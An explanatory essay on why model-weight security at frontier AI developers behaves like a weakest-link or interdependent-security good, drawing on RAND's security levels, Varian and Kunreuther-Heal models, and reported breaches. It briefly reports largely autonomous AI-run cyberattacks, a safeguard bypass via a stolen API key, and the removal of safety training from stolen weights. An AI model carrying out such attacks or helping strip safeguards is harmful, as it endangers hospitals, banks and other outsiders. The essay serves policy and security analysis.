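# Weakest-link and interdependent security among frontier AI developers

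## Why does a break-in at one AI developer concern the others?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Only a few companies do this, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and their best models are fairly similar in capability. Each company pays to protect its own models, but a thief needs to steal a model from only one of them to get most of the capability that the others are protecting.

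Economists studied similar problems long before AI companies faced them. Jack Hirshleifer and Hal Varian studied what they called weakest-link goods, shared benefits that are only as good as the smallest contribution. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied interdependent security, where a party's risk depends on both its own protection and that of others. Whether either theory applies to AI developers depends on what a thief could steal and whom the theft would hurt.

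### Model weights

The AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are very large files of numbers, called model weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly as the model processes huge amounts of text and other data, and the model's abilities end up stored in them. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable computers.

RAND (2024), a US research organisation with long ties to national security work, focused its study of AI theft on the weights because they are the product of a model's expensive inputs, which are data, computing power and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is much cheaper, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens by RAND's estimate (a token is a piece of a word, and three words make about four tokens). At that rate,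 $78 million would buy a thief more than 15 trillion tokens of answers. The figures are from 2024 and the models are old, but the gap between training and running costs explains why someone might rather steal weights than train a model. The thief also needs the architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but RAND thinks it may be possible to work that out from the structure of the weights.

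A developer cannot take back a stolen copy of its model. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not know about the theft, and the thief can easily make more copies. Misuse of a model on the developer's own machines is a much milder problem. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model. They had used it to run Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Nobody took the model's weights. If the contractors had taken them, Anthropic could not have stopped the misuse by shutting off access.

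Whoever steals a model's weights can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on protecting datacentres and weights. The nearest legal comparison is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) observes that the developer of such a model also loses control once the weights are out. A government that steals weights may keep them to itself, share them, or lose them to another thief, and the original owner cannot control which of these happens.

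### Private loss and shared harm

Part of the damage from a theft falls on the company that was robbed. A rival can now offer a similar product without paying to train the model, so the company loses some of its lead, along with revenue and probably some reputation. This private loss is a real motive for security spending. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes OpenAI introducing stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. The company reportedly sped this up after the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a competing model, allegedly with the help of distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Distillation copies only part of a model's ability and doesn't take its weights, but even that apparently led OpenAI to spend more on security.

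The rest of the damage falls on people who have no stake in the company. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, it said it hoped to prevent a wave of cyberattacks on targets like banks, power grids and hospitals. A stolen copy in hostile hands would bring the same danger, and the hospitals would not be able to recover their losses from Anthropic. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* draws on a study of US datacentres that also distinguishes the risk to tech companies' money from the risk to national security.

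The size of the shared harm depends on what is already freely available. Some researchers told Fortune that smaller, cheaper, openly available models may already do much of what Mythos can do. To the extent they are right, a theft of Mythos adds little harm. The shared harm comes from the theft of near-frontier capabilities, meaning those that only the best few models have and freely downloadable models do not yet have.

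More than one company has a model with strong hacking ability at any given time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up, reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and that a version of OpenAI's GPT 5.5 solved a complex simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute. A thief who wanted hacking ability could have been satisfied with either. Developers also hold models that they do not sell, so a thief might get a more capable model than any customer can buy. Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 risk report that it had an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks its theft would be extremely bad (thezvi 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

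Suppose a thief steals developer A's model, which is about as good as developer B's. B loses most of its lead over the thief, even though nothing of its own was stolen. B's staff and customers are also exposed to any harm done with the stolen model. B may be broken into next, because the thief can use a stolen model that is good at hacking to attack other companies, and because a break-in can spread through any suppliers that A and B share. B might also gain some of A's unhappy customers, so it is hard to say in general whether the break-in would raise or lower B's profits.

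### Some terms from economics

An externality is a cost or benefit to others that a party doesn't take into account when making a choice. For example, someone who burns rubbish on washing day saves a trip to the tip but makes the neighbours' sheets smell of smoke.

In a hypothetical case, a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and a security programme costing $100 million a year would cut the yearly chance of theft by three percentage points. The programme would save the developer an expected $60 million a year (3% of $2 billion), which is less than it costs, so the developer declines it. Counting everyone's losses, the expected saving is $360 million a year (3% of $12 billion), well above the cost. Even a careful and well-informed developer can therefore make the wrong choice for society if it counts only its own losses.

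A public good benefits everyone in a group, whoever paid for it. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement even for a household that didn't contribute. Keeping near-frontier capability away from thieves is a public good in this sense. Free-riding means spending less on a shared benefit because others' spending supplies it. A household may keep its money if it expects the neighbours to buy the lamp anyway. A developer might hope to do the same with security, although it's not clear that this can work when a single break-in spoils the benefit for everybody.

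A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Drivers keep right in France and left in Britain, and in either country a driver who switched sides alone would risk a collision. The same situation can therefore have more than one equilibrium, and people may not end up in the better one. Weak security at every developer could be an equilibrium too, if no company gains by improving alone.

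### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale for protecting model weights has become the usual way to compare developers. To build it, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, then defined each security level (SL) by the class of attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

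| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Standard commercial security products, access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Industry best practice, applied everywhere |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
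| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

Each security level includes the requirements of the levels below it. RAND also warns that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, so excellent software defences are of limited use if a spy can bribe an engineer. In 2024 it judged SL5 "currently not possible" and estimated that some of the measures needed against the strongest attackers might take around five years to develop and deploy.

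RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Attackers have also changed since 2024. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) says it has found largely autonomous AI-run attacks in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. It first documented this method in a suspected state-sponsored campaign in November 2025. RAND's scale still applies, because it defines classes by what attackers can do and gives the familiar names only as examples. But a developer that prepared for the criminals of 2024 may be unprepared for what criminals can do now.

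### Where developers stand in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Other outlets worded the rating slightly differently. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, and EconoTimes, in *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), put both companies "at or just below" SL3, and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) says the equivalent in Hebrew. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, writes "at or below", which could also mean a much lower level. The narrower wording is probably right. It fits Brianna Rosen's comment to the Financial Times that the companies are "not even fully" at SL3. Rosen is a former US National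 Security Council official who has studied both companies.

The rating comes from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the story, as Faisal notes. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about precision, but the company's own August risk report supports the reviewers on the main question. In it, Anthropic says its current safeguards don't cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer meets the standard it thinks such models require.

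Less is known about the other developers. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on reaching SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3. A few might have had parts of SL4 in place, and some seemed to be much lower. This estimate was informal and is now a year and a half old, and Thiergart said that developers do not state their levels publicly. Still, if security varied nearly that much, some other developers may be easier to break into than the two companies in the news.

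Moving up the scale is expensive. Mehta reports Rosen's view that better protection would also mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow the development of models. A company in a race will feel that delay at once. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do a lot more and that the government should require it. Her view is roughly what one would expect if much of the harm from a theft falls on outsiders. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies have already been hiring from US intelligence to counter foreign spies.

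Attackers much less capable than a state can also break into an AI developer. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI using Claude, which is made by OpenAI's closest competitor. They were working within a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), so the break-in was a test of OpenAI's defences, not a theft.

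### Known thefts and leaks

Public reports are a poor guide to how often attackers steal model weights. RAND notes that most intrusions by well-resourced attackers last for years before discovery, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders would probably see no sign of a successful theft by a capable state.

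Weights have escaped in other ways. RAND counts one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A Meta language model leaked in 2023, and in January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked.

RAND argues that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, and that a developer deciding how much protection a model needs should ask whether comparable capabilities are already available elsewhere. When several developers hold models of similar strength, a model stolen from a competitor also counts as available elsewhere. The claim to be examined is therefore that a breach at any one developer leaks near-frontier capability and may waste what the others spent on guarding it.

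## If security is only as good as the weakest developer's, is free-riding the problem?

Each developer benefits from the others' security, but it can free-ride only if their spending can replace its own. A rival's excellent defences don't fix the holes in the developer's own network. In the standard models of weakest-link goods, the parties can still end up badly protected, but mostly for reasons other than free-riding.

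### Three ways of combining effort

Jack Hirshleifer introduced weakest-link goods in 1983 with a story about a low-lying island called Anarchia, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each islander builds a dyke along his own part of the coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone, so anyone who built higher than that wasted the extra work.

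Hirshleifer compared this case with two others. For a total-effort good, the sum of everyone's efforts counts, as with a jointly built wall if only its overall strength matters. For a best-shot good, only the largest effort counts. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) gives the example of research, where the largest effort makes the breakthrough for everyone.

AI security depends partly on companies' combined effort, partly on the best single effort, and partly on the weakest. Reports about attackers' methods probably add up across companies, and a defensive tool that one company publishes may be enough for all of them. Keeping a capability from a thief who would accept any company's model comes closest to depending on the weakest company's security.

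Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, put the three rules into one formula. Each party chooses an effort x, which costs it c per unit. The efforts combine into F, which is their sum, their minimum or their maximum. P(F) is the chance that the system holds, and it rises with F, but by less and less. If the system holds, the party gets a value v, so its expected payoff is

v·P(F) − c·x

For AI developers, P could be the chance that nobody steals a near-frontier model from any of them this year, and v could be what a given developer would lose if somebody did.

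If one party's effort alone determined F, that party would add effort until the benefit of the last unit equaled its cost, so that v·P′(x) = c, where P′ is the slope of P. The solution is the party's preferred level of protection, and it depends only on the ratio of benefit to cost, v/c.

A convenient choice of P is 1 − e^(−x). The preferred level is then ln(v/c), and the chance of success at that level is 1 − c/v. If three developers have stakes of 20, 10 and 4, and each unit of effort costs each of them 1, their preferred levels are 3.00, 2.30 and 1.39, with success chances of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.75.

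### Total effort leaves one party paying

In the total-effort case, each party wants total effort to reach its own preferred level and doesn't care who supplies it. Its best response is therefore to make up the difference between that level and what the others contribute, or to contribute nothing if they already exceed it.

Suppose the developer with a stake of 20 contributes 2 units of effort and the one with a stake of 10 contributes 1. The total is 3.00, which is what the first developer wants. The second gains only about 0.5 from its last unit (10 × e^(−3)), less than the unit's cost of 1, so it cuts back. The first developer fills the gap, and this continues until it supplies all the effort. It ends up with 16.0 after costs, while the developer with the stake of 10 gets 9.5 and the smallest gets 3.8 without contributing. Varian shows that whenever the parties' ratios of benefit to cost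 differ, the one with the highest ratio supplies all the effort and the others free-ride.

The developer doing the work also stops too early for the group, because it ignores the others' combined stake of 14. If it counted all three stakes, it would raise its effort to 3.53, and the chance of success would rise to 0.97. The wrong developer may also be doing the work. The group would want whichever developer can supply security most efficiently to do it, but if that developer has the smallest stake, it has the least reason to.

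*Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) shows that a best-shot good can have several equilibria, each with a different party paying alone. Varian's treatment of the best-shot rule as equivalent, with the party that has the highest ratio paying, is therefore a bit too simple. In the example, the developer with a stake of 10 could pay. The developer with a stake of 20 would then get 18 without paying, more than the 16.0 it would get by paying for better security itself.

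### Weakest link makes everyone match

Now let F be the minimum of the parties' efforts. Effort above the lowest of the others' efforts adds no security, and no party goes above its own preferred level, so each party's best response is the smaller of the two.

All three developers therefore choose the same effort in equilibrium, and any common level from zero to 1.39 is an equilibrium. If all are at 1.00, for example, none gains by going higher alone, and each would lose by going lower. If all are at zero, a developer that spent money alone would waste it. Above 1.39, the developer with a stake of 4 prefers to cut back, and the others then do the same. Everyone prefers 1.39 to any lower level, so the best equilibrium is the level that the developer with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost would choose. The chance of success there is 0.75.

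*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985) corrects a diagram in Hirshleifer's original article that got these best responses wrong. In the corrected two-party version, each party matches the other only up to its own preferred level, and the equilibrium is the lower of the two preferred levels. The efficient level is between the two. Within that range, one party can gain only at the other's expense, which is why the more cautious party can't simply persuade the other to do more.

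Here are the figures for the three developers. The combined payoff is the sum of what they get after costs.

| Rule and outcome | Effort by the developers with stakes of 20, 10 and 4 | Chance of success | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, worst equilibrium | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weakest link, best equilibrium | 1.39 each | 0.75 | 21.3 |
| Weakest link, joint optimum | 2.43 each | 0.91 | 23.7 |
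| Total effort, equilibrium | 3.00, 0, 0 | 0.95 | 29.3 |
| Total effort, joint optimum | 3.53 between them | 0.97 | 29.5 |

Under total effort, one developer supplies all the protection and the others free-ride, yet the system is safer than under weakest link. This is partly because one developer's spending protects everyone, whereas under weakest link all three developers must pay for each unit of protection. Even the level of protection that is best for the group as a whole is therefore lower under weakest link.

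A developer can be the weakest link even if others have less to lose. A developer with a stake of 20 that pays 5 for each unit of effort also has a ratio of 4, and it would hold everyone to the same 0.75. Security also slows model development, which hurts a company in a race, so a developer with a very valuable model could still be the weakest link if it can't bear the delay.

### With identical parties there is no shortfall

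Suppose instead that all three developers have a stake of 10. In the best weakest-link equilibrium, each then exerts an effort of 2.30, and the chance of success is 0.90. This effort level also maximises their combined payoff, and Varian proves that the same holds for any number of identical parties. When security depends on total effort, identical parties do fall short of the joint optimum. The chance of success in equilibrium is still 0.90, while the joint optimum would give 0.97.

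When a party picks its preferred level, it ignores the benefit to the other two of a higher minimum. It also ignores their costs, although the minimum rises only if they raise their efforts too. With identical parties, these omissions cancel exactly. For the group, the condition is that the sum of the stakes times P′ equals the sum of the costs. With three identical parties this is 3v·P′ = 3c, which simplifies to the condition each already uses, v·P′ = c. Under total effort the omissions don't cancel, because one party's effort helps the other two without costing them anything.

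So weakest-link protection falls short for the parties themselves only when their stakes or costs differ, or when they have settled on a poor equilibrium. In the three-developer example, the stakes of 20, 10 and 4 add up to 34. If that total were split equally, each developer would have a stake of 11.3, and they could reach the joint optimum of 0.91 without any agreement. The uneven split alone lowers the best equilibrium to 0.75.

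An agreement to move from 0.75 to 0.91 would be hard to sustain without side payments. The developer with a stake of 20 would gain about 2.2 and the one with a stake of 10 about 0.6, but the smallest would refuse because it would lose about 0.4. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, find the same pattern more generally. Identical parties don't need to coordinate their policies, but unequal parties would benefit from cooperation, which fails unless some of them can pay others. With well-designed payments, even an agreement that includes everyone can be stable. In the example, a combined payment of between 0.4 and 2.8 from the two larger developers to the smallest could leave all three better off.

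Sending money to a competitor would be odd for an AI company, but non-cash help, such as shared security tools, might have some of the same effect.

### Reaching the good equilibrium

Even identical developers could be stuck at zero security, or at any other level below the one they all want. But Hirshleifer and Varian both thought the best equilibrium was the natural one to expect, since everybody prefers it.

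Varian gives a better argument for this, in which the parties move in turn and can see what earlier ones did. Suppose the developer with a stake of 20 goes first. It knows the others will match it up to 1.39 and no further, so it chooses 1.39 and they match it. If the smallest developer goes first, it chooses 1.39 for itself and the others match it. The poor equilibria disappear in either order, because the first mover no longer has to fear that its effort will be wasted.

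Under total effort, moving in sequence can lower the chance of success. With only the two larger developers, the one with a stake of 20 could go first and contribute nothing. The other would then supply its own preferred level of effort, and the chance of success would fall from 0.95 to 0.90. The first mover would be content with this because it gets an expected benefit of 18 without contributing.

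The weakest-link argument holds only if later movers can see the effort and trust that it will last. AI developers mostly keep their security levels private, as Thiergart noted, so a company that spends heavily can't count on its rivals noticing. The company could also cut back later, which Varian's model rules out.

Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"*, study what happens when the parties don't know each other's costs. In their opening case, which is close to this one, two countries guard advanced weapons from a common enemy that will try to get them from the less protected source. A party's last unit of effort helps only if everyone else has done at least as much, so the party weights its benefit by the probability that they have. Each party therefore makes a little less effort than it otherwise would, and even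 the best equilibrium is inefficient, although the parties start out with the same prospects.

The loss from not knowing each other's costs can be large. In one case that fits Barbieri and Malueg's formulas, two parties each have a cost between 0 and 1, with low costs more likely than high ones (the chance of a cost below c is the square root of c). The average level of the shared good is 1/3 if each party knows only its own cost and 1/2 if each knows both. Barbieri and Malueg find that the parties can get the full benefit by telling each other their exact costs, and that doing so truthfully is an equilibrium. But if security reasons allow them to say only whether conditions are roughly good or bad, they can't be sincere in equilibrium. AI companies are probably closer to the second situation, since a detailed account of their defences would also help attackers.

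A legal standard could help with both problems. Varian considers a negligence rule, which makes a party pay for the others' losses only if the system fails and that party's effort was below a required level. If a court set that level at 2.43 in the example, the developer with a stake of 4 would face another 30 in losses if it fell short, so it would comply as long as the others did. Varian notes that other equilibria remain, but the standard gives everyone an obvious level to aim for. Making each party pay for any failure, whatever its effort, does not work in general under weakest link, because a party that can expect compensation has less reason to protect itself.

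### Harm to outsiders

Varian's joint optimum adds up only the stakes of the parties in his model. That may be reasonable for a computer system whose users also maintain it, but for AI developers it leaves out the banks and hospitals that a thief might attack with a stolen AI model.

Suppose outsiders have five times as much at stake as the three developers together, as in the earlier $2 billion and $10 billion example. The outsiders' stake is then 170, and the optimum for developers and outsiders combined becomes 4.22 units of effort from each developer. The chance of failure is 1.5% at that level, compared with 8.8% at the developers' own joint optimum and 25% at their best equilibrium. Paying the smallest developer to do more would close most of the gap between 25% and 1.5%, but the developers would stop at 8.8% because they have no reason to go further.

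Identical developers also accept more risk than is best for society. Three developers with stakes of 10 each would settle at a 10% chance of failure, which is right for them. If outsiders' stake is again five times the developers' combined stake, the right figure for society would be 1.7%. Private and social interests therefore agree only within the group, and I wouldn't take Varian's result as a reason to leave AI security to the companies. The shortfall among identical developers comes from ignoring the harm to outsiders, not from free-riding, so coordination among the developers would not remove it.

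### When extra effort still counts

Security that depends only on the weakest developer is an extreme case. A thief who robs the least protected developer may get a somewhat worse model or take longer, in which case good security at other developers still helps. Economists call this kind of shared security a weaker-link good, an idea that Arce and Sandler credit partly to the economist Richard Cornes. The lowest effort has the most influence on the shared level, the next lowest has somewhat less, and so on. Arce and Sandler's examples include protection against computer viruses among networked users.

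Free-riding can return once effort above the lowest contribution also counts. Arce and Sandler analyze two small games in which two parties can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. In the milder game, each party receives a benefit of 2 if one contributes a single unit, 4 if each contributes one, and 8 if each contributes two. Both contributing two is an equilibrium, as in the strict weakest-link case. But there are also equilibria in which one party contributes one unit and the other nothing, or one contributes two units and the other contributes one, which they call "easy-riding".

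Returns diminish more sharply in their other game. A single unit gives each party a benefit of 3, and two units from each raise that benefit to 8. This leaves each party with 4 after costs, but either could get 4.5 by dropping to one unit, so the outcome is not stable. In the only equilibria where nobody randomises, one party contributes a single unit and the other free-rides, with payoffs of 1 and 3 respectively.

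Hirshleifer suggested a simple formula for cases between total effort and weakest link: a weighted sum of the efforts, with the most weight on the smallest. Equal weights give total effort, and putting all the weight on the smallest gives weakest link. Suppose that in the three-developer example the smallest effort has a weight of 1 and the other two have a weight of 0.1. Everyone at zero is no longer an equilibrium, because the developer with a stake of 20 gains by making an effort alone. This small weight on the larger efforts removes the worst outcomes, and the possible success chances range from 0.50 to 0.75. Raising that weight to 0.25 brings back free-riding. The developer with the largest stake then makes all the effort, and the success chance is 0.80.

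Cornes and Hartley reach a less encouraging result with a smoother formula, in which the influence of each party's effort changes gradually. Under their assumptions, a weaker-link good has exactly one equilibrium. As they bring the formula closer to a strict minimum, with identical parties, this equilibrium approaches one that is lower than the best equilibrium in the weakest-link case. The level it approaches falls as the number of parties grows.

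In their worked example, each party divides a budget of 100 between private spending and the shared good, with equal weight on both. In the best weakest-link equilibrium, each party contributes 50. In the near-weakest-link equilibrium, each contributes 33 if there are two parties, 17 if there are five, and 9 if there are ten. With a smooth formula, a party that raises its effort alone gets only about 1/n of the improvement it would get if all n parties raised theirs together, so it stops early. By this reasoning, three developers with stakes of 10 in Varian's formula would reach 0.70, compared with 0.90 in the best strict weakest-link equilibrium.

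This makes me less confident in the benign result for identical parties, which depends on their reaching the best of many equilibria. A small change in how their efforts combine can lead them to a much worse one. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, report that free-riding should in theory be least under weakest link, and their experiments broadly agree. But Cornes and Hartley note that other experiments do not support the idea that people settle on the best equilibrium.

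Brooks objects to the island story. An islander who wants more protection than his neighbour can build a dyke around all of his land, including the inland side. This costs more, but he stays dry whatever the neighbour does, so the shared minimum doesn't limit him. Brooks thinks most of the standard examples have this flaw.

AI developers can do something similar for part of what they have at stake. A company with strong security keeps its own weights, its unreleased work and some of its reputation even if a competitor is robbed. Suppose half of each developer's stake in the three-developer example is private. The developers with stakes of 20 and 10 would then protect themselves to 0.90 and 0.80 regardless of what the others did. The smallest would choose 0.75, and that would be the only equilibrium. The shared protection would be no better than before, but nobody could get stuck at zero.

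This works only if the private part of each developer's stake is large enough. If it is only a twentieth of the stake, zero effort by everyone is an equilibrium again. A developer whose rivals hold models of similar strength may be close to that case, since a theft from any of them would erase much of its lead.

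## Why might a developer skip protection that it would buy if the others were protected?

In the weakest-link model, a developer that is the only one to protect itself gains nothing unless part of its stake is private. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, each party can pay to remove its own risk but not the further risk it faces from the others. Protection is therefore always worth something, but it is worth less when the others are unprotected.

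The main example in *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) is airline baggage. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland. According to the paper, terrorists had checked in the bag containing the bomb in Malta, with an airline that had minimal security. The bag changed planes at Frankfurt and Heathrow, and nobody inspected it at either airport because staff assumed this had been done in Malta. Pan Am could have screened every bag its own passengers checked in and still lost the plane.

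### Two airlines

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) sets out the basic model with two identical airlines. Each decides whether to screen the bags its passengers check in. On any trip, an airline that doesn't screen has a chance p of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a chance q of loading one that is transferred to the other airline and explodes there. An airline loses L if a bomb explodes on its plane. Screening costs c per trip and removes both chances, but neither airline has time to check bags arriving from the other. Even an airline that screens is therefore exposed to contagion, which is harm that reaches one party because another failed to protect itself.

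Kunreuther and Heal use p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1000 and c = 185. The probabilities are far too high for a real airline, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. Each cell below gives the expected cost to airline 1, then to airline 2.

| | Airline 2 screens | Airline 2 does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline 1 screens** | c and c (185 and 185) | c + qL and pL (285 and 200) |
| **Airline 1 does not screen** | pL and c + qL (200 and 285) | pL + (1−p)qL for both (280 and 280) |

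If neither airline screens, each expects to lose 200 to bombs from its own passengers. A bomb from the other airline adds to the loss only if the plane has not already blown up. There is a 0.8 chance that it has not, so the other airline's bombs add 80 to the expected loss instead of 100.

If airline 2 screens, airline 1 pays 185 if it screens and expects to lose 200 if it doesn't, so it screens. It would do so at any cost below pL, which is 200. If airline 2 doesn't screen, airline 1's expected cost is 285 with screening and 280 without, so it doesn't screen. Screening is worthwhile in this case only if c + qL < pL + (1−p)qL, which simplifies to c < pL(1−q), or c < 180.

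The difference between the two limits is pqL, or 20. It comes from the trips on which both airlines would have let a bomb through to the same plane. Airline 1's screening would stop one of the bombs, but the plane would be lost anyway.

| Cost of screening | What the airlines do | What would be cheapest for both |
|---|---|---|
| Below 180 | Both screen | Both screen |
| 180 to 200 | Either both screen or neither does | Both screen |
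| 200 to 280 | Neither screens | Both screen |
| Above 280 | Neither screens | Neither screens |

The 2002 draft reverses the bounds of the second range, giving pL < c < pL(1−q), which no cost could satisfy. The 2004 paper gives the range correctly.

Identical airlines always end up making the same choice. If screening is worthwhile for one airline while another is unprotected, it is even more worthwhile when all the others are protected, so the last unprotected airline would want to screen too. Airlines with different costs can make different choices. If screening costs one airline 170 and another 210, the first screens and the second doesn't. The first then has an expected cost of 270, including the risk from the second, while the second has an expected cost of only 200.

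### Coordination problem or prisoner's dilemma

When screening costs between 180 and 200, the airlines have a coordination problem. Both prefer that both screen, and neither would then want to stop. An airline would skip screening only if it doubted that the other would screen. The value of screening to airline 1 is 180 plus 20 times the probability that airline 2 screens. At a cost of 185, airline 1 will screen if it thinks airline 2 is more than 25% likely to. At a cost of 195, it needs to be more than 75% sure.

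If screening costs between 200 and 280, the airlines are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by not screening, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both screened. Suppose screening costs 240. If both screen, each pays 240, and if neither does, each expects to lose 280. But an airline that is certain the other will screen can still reduce its expected cost from 240 to 200 by not screening.

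Reassurance can solve the coordination problem. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association, IATA, could have persuaded its members that they would all gain from screening. If screening costs 185, neither airline would then have a reason to stop. If it costs 240, both would, so the payoffs have to change. At that cost, a fine of more than 40 for not screening would keep both airlines screening once they had started, and a fine of more than 60 would make an airline screen even if the other didn't. At a cost of 185, a fine of just over 5 would be enough to get both started. Nobody would have to pay the fine if everyone complied, whereas a subsidy with the same effect would still cost money.

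Making each airline pay for the damage it causes the other would also work in principle. An airline would then screen at any cost up to (p + q)L, or 300 with these numbers, if the other also screened. But a court would have to establish whose bag had exploded, and Kunreuther and Heal point out that this took many months of forensic work after Lockerbie. Showing which developer's stolen model a hacker had used would probably be no easier.

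Before asking AI developers to reassure one another, it is therefore worth checking whether each would buy the protection if all its rivals had it. The developer that declined a $100 million programme in the earlier example would still decline it if a rival promised to buy the same one.

### From two parties to many

Adding more airlines hardly changes the result, because a bomb can explode only once. If there are n airlines, a dangerous bag that changes airlines goes to only one of the other n−1. The chance that a given airline receives it from a given careless one is q/(n−1). If none of the others screen, the expected loss that they inflict on an airline that does is

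X = {1 − [1 − q/(n−1)]^(n−1)}L

The airline will screen regardless of what the others do if c is below p(L − X). With ten airlines, X is 95.7 and this threshold is 180.9. (The 2002 draft gives X as 19.1, which is p times X, but its threshold is right.) The threshold approaches 181 as the number of airlines grows, because more airlines might pass on a bomb but each is less likely to pass it to any particular airline.

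A computer virus can infect every machine on a network without using itself up. Kunreuther and Heal therefore give each unprotected computer the full chance q of infecting each of the others, including protected ones. The expected loss from the others then becomes

X = [1 − (1−q)^(n−1)]L

and the limit becomes pL(1−q)^(n−1). This is the value of protection to a party on its own, multiplied by the chance that none of the others infects it anyway. The table uses the same p, q and L as before.

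| Number of parties | Airlines: cost below which a party protects itself whatever the others do | Computer network: the same limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180.0 | 180 |
| 3 | 180.5 | 162 |
| 5 | 180.7 | 131 |
| 10 | 180.9 | 77 |
| 20 | 180.9 | 27 |
| Very many | 181.0 | 0 |

In both cases, a party will still pay up to 200 for protection if everyone else is protected. The range of costs at which either everyone or nobody invests therefore runs from 77 to 200 with ten computers, compared with 180 to 200 with two. The fine needed to make a party invest even if nobody else does is also larger with more computers. If protection costs 185, the fine must exceed 54 with five computers and 108 with ten.

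In a February 2002 version of the paper, Kunreuther and Heal stated that protection on such a network is never worth buying alone if it costs anything. That is true only in the limit of very many parties. With three or five parties, a fairly cheap measure is still worth buying alone, which matters because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers.

The prisoner's dilemma also covers a wider range of costs on a network. With five unprotected computers, each party expects to lose 475, so all would gain from joint protection at any cost up to that figure, but none would voluntarily pay more than 200. The prisoner's dilemma therefore covers costs from 200 to 475, a range of 275, while the coordination problem covers costs from 131 to 200, a range of 69. Better communication would help only in the coordination range.

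*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reaches a similar result for AI agents (systems that act on their own) in finance. When harm can spread among the agents, their operators spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows in proportion to how far the harm can spread. The paper's numbers are only illustrative, as are Kunreuther and Heal's.

### Why a stolen model is more like a virus

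A thief who takes developer A's model can use it to compete with developers B, C and D at the same time, and using it against one doesn't make it less useful against the others. In this sense the stolen capability is a "public bad", the term Kunreuther and Heal use for a computer virus, in contrast to a bomb, which is a "private bad".

The harm to outsiders works the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a thief lacks the reputational, legal and commercial reasons a legitimate developer has to deploy a model safely.

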